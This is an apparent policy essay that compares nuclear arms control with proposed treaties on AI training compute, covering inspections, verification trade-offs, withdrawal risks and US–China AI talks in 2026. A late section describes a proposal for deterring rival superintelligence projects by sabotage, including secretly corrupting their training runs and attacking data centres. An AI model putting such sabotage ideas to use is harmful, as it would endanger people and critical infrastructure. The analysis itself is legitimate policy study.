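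Other works cover mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could object to a chip agreement run by the United States and its allies for the same reason. The differences between chips and uranium don't affect this lesson, because it concerns how a rival sees an unequal offer.

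Nuclear history can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. In the 1940s, statesmen seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work, but never did. Researchers can study that proposal in detail, though it does not show that a similar monopoly over compute would be feasible.

Hatz's selection of works probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is. The review included only works that examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth and drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations for AI. Scholars who considered the comparison useless would have had little reason to write such works.

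The defence is also less useful for proposals that copy nuclear institutions directly, because those proposals depend on the technologies being alike in certain ways. An export condition like the NPT's can persuade a country to accept inspections only if the country can't easily get chips elsewhere. Inspectors can enforce a compute limit only if they can find the chips and determine how much training the chips have been used for.

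## Why nuclear arms control breaks down and what that implies for compute

Even a well-designed inspection system works only while governments want it to. Some nuclear agreements failed because the two sides never accepted the terms, and others because a member cheated, left or decided the agreement no longer suited it. A compute treaty could fail in the same ways.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority and give up its own bombs, but only once the controls were running. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb while the United States kept several. It would also have lost its Security Council veto over punishments for violations. Moscow wanted existing weapons destroyed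 first and controls set up later.

A different order might not have saved the plan. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence thought most likely.

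The United States would also enter negotiations over compute with a lead. If a treaty froze each country's stock of chips, China would stay behind for as long as the treaty lasted. Equal limits would look fairer to China, but the United States would have to give up its advantage.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three visits a year, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations.

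An example with invented numbers shows what was at stake. Suppose there are 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors choose sites at random.

| Visits a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 35% |
| 7 | 10% | 65% |

Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. But even if they had made seven visits, a country could probably have carried out a single test without being caught.

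The negotiators also never agreed on inspection procedures. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the other side's territory. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

One reason training runs could be harder to catch than weapons tests is that a developer may need only one successful large run, whereas a country that needs many tests to perfect a weapon risks detection with each one. However, a data centre stays in place for years, so inspectors who miss it the first time can look again.

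### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha, fearing that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraq then expanded its secret work on enriching uranium, partly with electromagnetic machines of a type the United States had used in the 1940s. Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, while the declared material appeared to be in order. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when UN teams uncovered and destroyed it.

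The IAEA responded with its stricter Additional Protocol, but accepting it is voluntary. Robichaud counts about 140 countries that have accepted it, but he thinks a patient and careful cheater would still probably succeed.

A compute treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness. Factory records would help, because most countries have to buy advanced chips from a few companies, whereas Iraq could build its own enrichment machines. But smuggled chips drop out of those records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 20 times the number needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Those chips are probably spread among many owners, so only some of them could be used together in one training run.

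### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. When the IAEA began inspections there in 1992, its samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

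The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Inspectors in North Korea caught a false declaration, but they could not make the government stay in the treaty, and it kept its reactor, plutonium and trained staff.

A country could likewise buy chips as a member of a compute treaty, then withdraw and keep them. Suppliers could refuse to sell it more, and its existing chips would be out of date within a few years, so leaving might be a greater disadvantage than it was in the nuclear case. But the country could still complete many training runs in those years.

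### The Iran deal and New START

Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept unusually thorough inspections. In return, the United States and other powers lifted many of their sanctions. American officials estimated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

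The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, objecting that important limits would expire and that Iran's missiles were not covered. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Perry World House judged in 2026 that their efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had so far not succeeded. According to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), the United States and Iran had settled by November 2026 into a "frozen war" of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

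The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, so better inspections would not have saved it. China knows that an American president could abandon a compute treaty just as easily.

The American–Russian treaty New START also failed for political reasons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections of the other's forces a year. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House says the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's growing arsenal would leave the United States with too few weapons. China was never a party to the treaty, and a compute agreement between the United States and China could come under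 similar strain if a third country built enough data centres to compete with them.

The wider nuclear system has also suffered. In May 2026 the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed final document, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third such failure in a row. This was a sign of distrust between the members, but the treaty remains in force and still binds them.

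### How much the treaties achieved

Despite these failures, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than experts once expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s onwards, among them Sweden, Canada and Australia. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more potential nuclear powers. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since, and South Africa dismantled all six of its weapons.

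The superpowers also kept verified limits for long periods. From 1988 their inspectors oversaw the destruction of almost 2,700 intermediate-range missiles. Except for about a year between treaties, each country allowed the other's inspectors in until 2020. But the limits did not stop them from building enormous arsenals. By Robichaud's count, the two countries had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Much of the later reduction probably happened because neither side still wanted so many weapons.

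The effect of the NPT is hard to separate from other causes, because countries that did not want the bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Robichaud gives alliances much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to protect allies that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. Export controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and the threat of sanctions or military attack discouraged others from trying. He thinks a widely shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these.

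Deterrence helped make the treaties possible. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the superpowers could agree on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The same study argues that major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

The treaties probably helped most with countries that could have built a bomb but preferred not to if their neighbours also held back. Argentina and Brazil, for example, each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's facilities.

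Compute treaties would have less support from these other causes. An American promise of protection gave West Germany a reason to do without its own bomb, but such a promise would not persuade a country to do without advanced AI. The norm against nuclear weapons grew out of what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. Robichaud adds that nuclear rules became strong only after about three decades and shocks such as India's test and the discovery in Iraq. His advice not to despair of weak early rules is sensible, but it assumes there is time to strengthen them.

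### Inspections and military secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a more general explanation for these failures. Each side needs to see enough of the other's activities to know that it is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to reassure one side and low enough to be safe for the other, and often no such level exists.

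One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War, which destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the UN inspectors. They argue that Iraq had reason to fear that full openness would make it easier to attack. American intelligence did use the inspections for spying, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998.

The same conflict would arise over training runs:

| What inspectors receive | How it helps them check a run | What a rival could also learn |
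|---|---|---|
| A site's power use | Roughly how much hardware is working | When and where important work is happening |
| A list of chips | The largest run the site could perform | The country's reserves and shortages |
| Training logs | Whether the run stayed within the limit | Methods worth copying |
| Copies of the parameters | Whether the logs are genuine | The model itself |

The evidence that best verifies compliance also reveals the most confidential information. Chips that could prove a fact about a training run without revealing anything else would ease this problem, but they are still at the research stage.

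Daley's main argument is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose American analysts develop an AI system that can tell from a data centre's power use whether it is training a model. The system might also reveal the model's size, so China insists on sending daily averages instead of second-by-second readings. Because the averages leave more doubt about compliance, the treaty's opponents in Congress demand site visits, which would expose even more.

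### A treaty on declared training runs

To examine these problems, Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Neither country may use chips covered by the agreement for a run above a set amount of compute unless it has declared the run and allowed monitoring. The agreement aims to prevent surprise and lets developers train models as large as they like, so it requires less of each country than a cap would.

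Each government would require by law that its developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. An office run by both countries would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips and other evidence. If something looked wrong, the office could request access to a site under agreed restrictions. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

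Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and American satellites find an undeclared Chinese data centre with enough power for 32,500 H100s. Those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 90 days, but they could also be running existing models for customers. The joint office asks to visit. China replies that the site does military work and offers summary records instead. The two governments have to decide how much doubt to accept, as the American and Soviet governments would have had to in 1963. An annual quota of visits would make refusals harder, but the United States and China would first have to agree on the number.

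Daley says the bargain makes sense only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. Otherwise the leader gains too much from secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent lead is worth ten times as much as it would cost the leader if its secrecy set off an emergency race. If p is the leader's estimate of the chance that its lead will become permanent, secrecy pays on average when:

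10p > 1 − p

This is true for any p above 1/11, or about 9 percent. A leader could therefore think its advantage will probably fade and still refuse monitoring. It has less reason to refuse if it also fears losing control of its own AI, because it then expects to gain less from winning.

Daley assumes, but does not claim to show, that the two countries have a common interest in warning each other. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes. The agreement would also need help from other countries with covered chips, or a developer could train its model in one of them.

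### Where compute is harder to limit

The warning time for compute could be very short. The Iran deal was meant to give other governments about a year to respond if Iran tried to build a bomb. A developer with all of OpenAI's 2025 capacity could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days. A 90-day run at that capacity would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4. Advance declarations would give governments warning before honest developers start a run, but a secret run could finish before anyone notices it.

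Compute limits also go out of date faster than limits on warheads. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as it had in 2011, whereas a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover each year, because better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. The two countries could let a joint commission revise the threshold each year, but each revision would be another possible source of disagreement.

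Perry World House considers rapid change a real but often overstated obstacle to agreements on military AI, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. This is a good argument for AI in command systems, but it applies less well to a model that can find ways into computer networks, since a small team could use it soon after training ends.

Private ownership may be less of a problem. Perry World House points out that commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to secret government programmes. But companies also have trade secrets, which make it harder to find an acceptable level of access.

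### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that does not depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, giving them good reason to stop it. The rivals might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. A major power that expected this response would have little to gain from trying.

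The main objection is that sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate, so it does not have to guess what its enemy will do. A saboteur has to recognise a dangerous project early enough to stop it, but no clear line separates that project from ordinary AI development. Each side might therefore attack too early on weak evidence, or hide its own work so well that the other side cannot respond in time. A mistaken attack between the United States and China could start a nuclear war.

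Supporters can reply that a threat can deter without being certain. A government might hold back if it saw a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth billions of dollars. But Israel's attack on Tuwaitha in 1981 did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and attacks on Iran have not settled the dispute over its programme. Large data centres are easier to hit than underground enrichment plants, though a developer could spread its work over many sites.

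Monitoring could make such a standoff safer or more dangerous. If each side declared its training runs, the other would have fewer reasons to suspect a secret bid for superintelligence, but it would also learn which buildings to attack.

### American–Chinese talks after the September summit

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit or inspect training. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

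President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Just before the summit, Trump had said that neither country wanted AI guardrails (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

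Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements are not arms control because they include no verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. The warning channel is also unfinished. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert.

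Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian republished by Wallstreetcn, suggests that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that fails to report one. Declaring training runs would require similar agreements and a way to measure compute.

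Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the US government announced new restrictions on Chinese access to chips. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In an interview, Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI but said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). China's official account mentioned no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

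On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

It is unclear whether the November round of AI talks between the United States and China took place. On November 24, the Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

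The United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections, but Bessent says chip restrictions will stay. He also says China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own chips. If China can do without American chips, it will have less reason to accept the offer, though Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.
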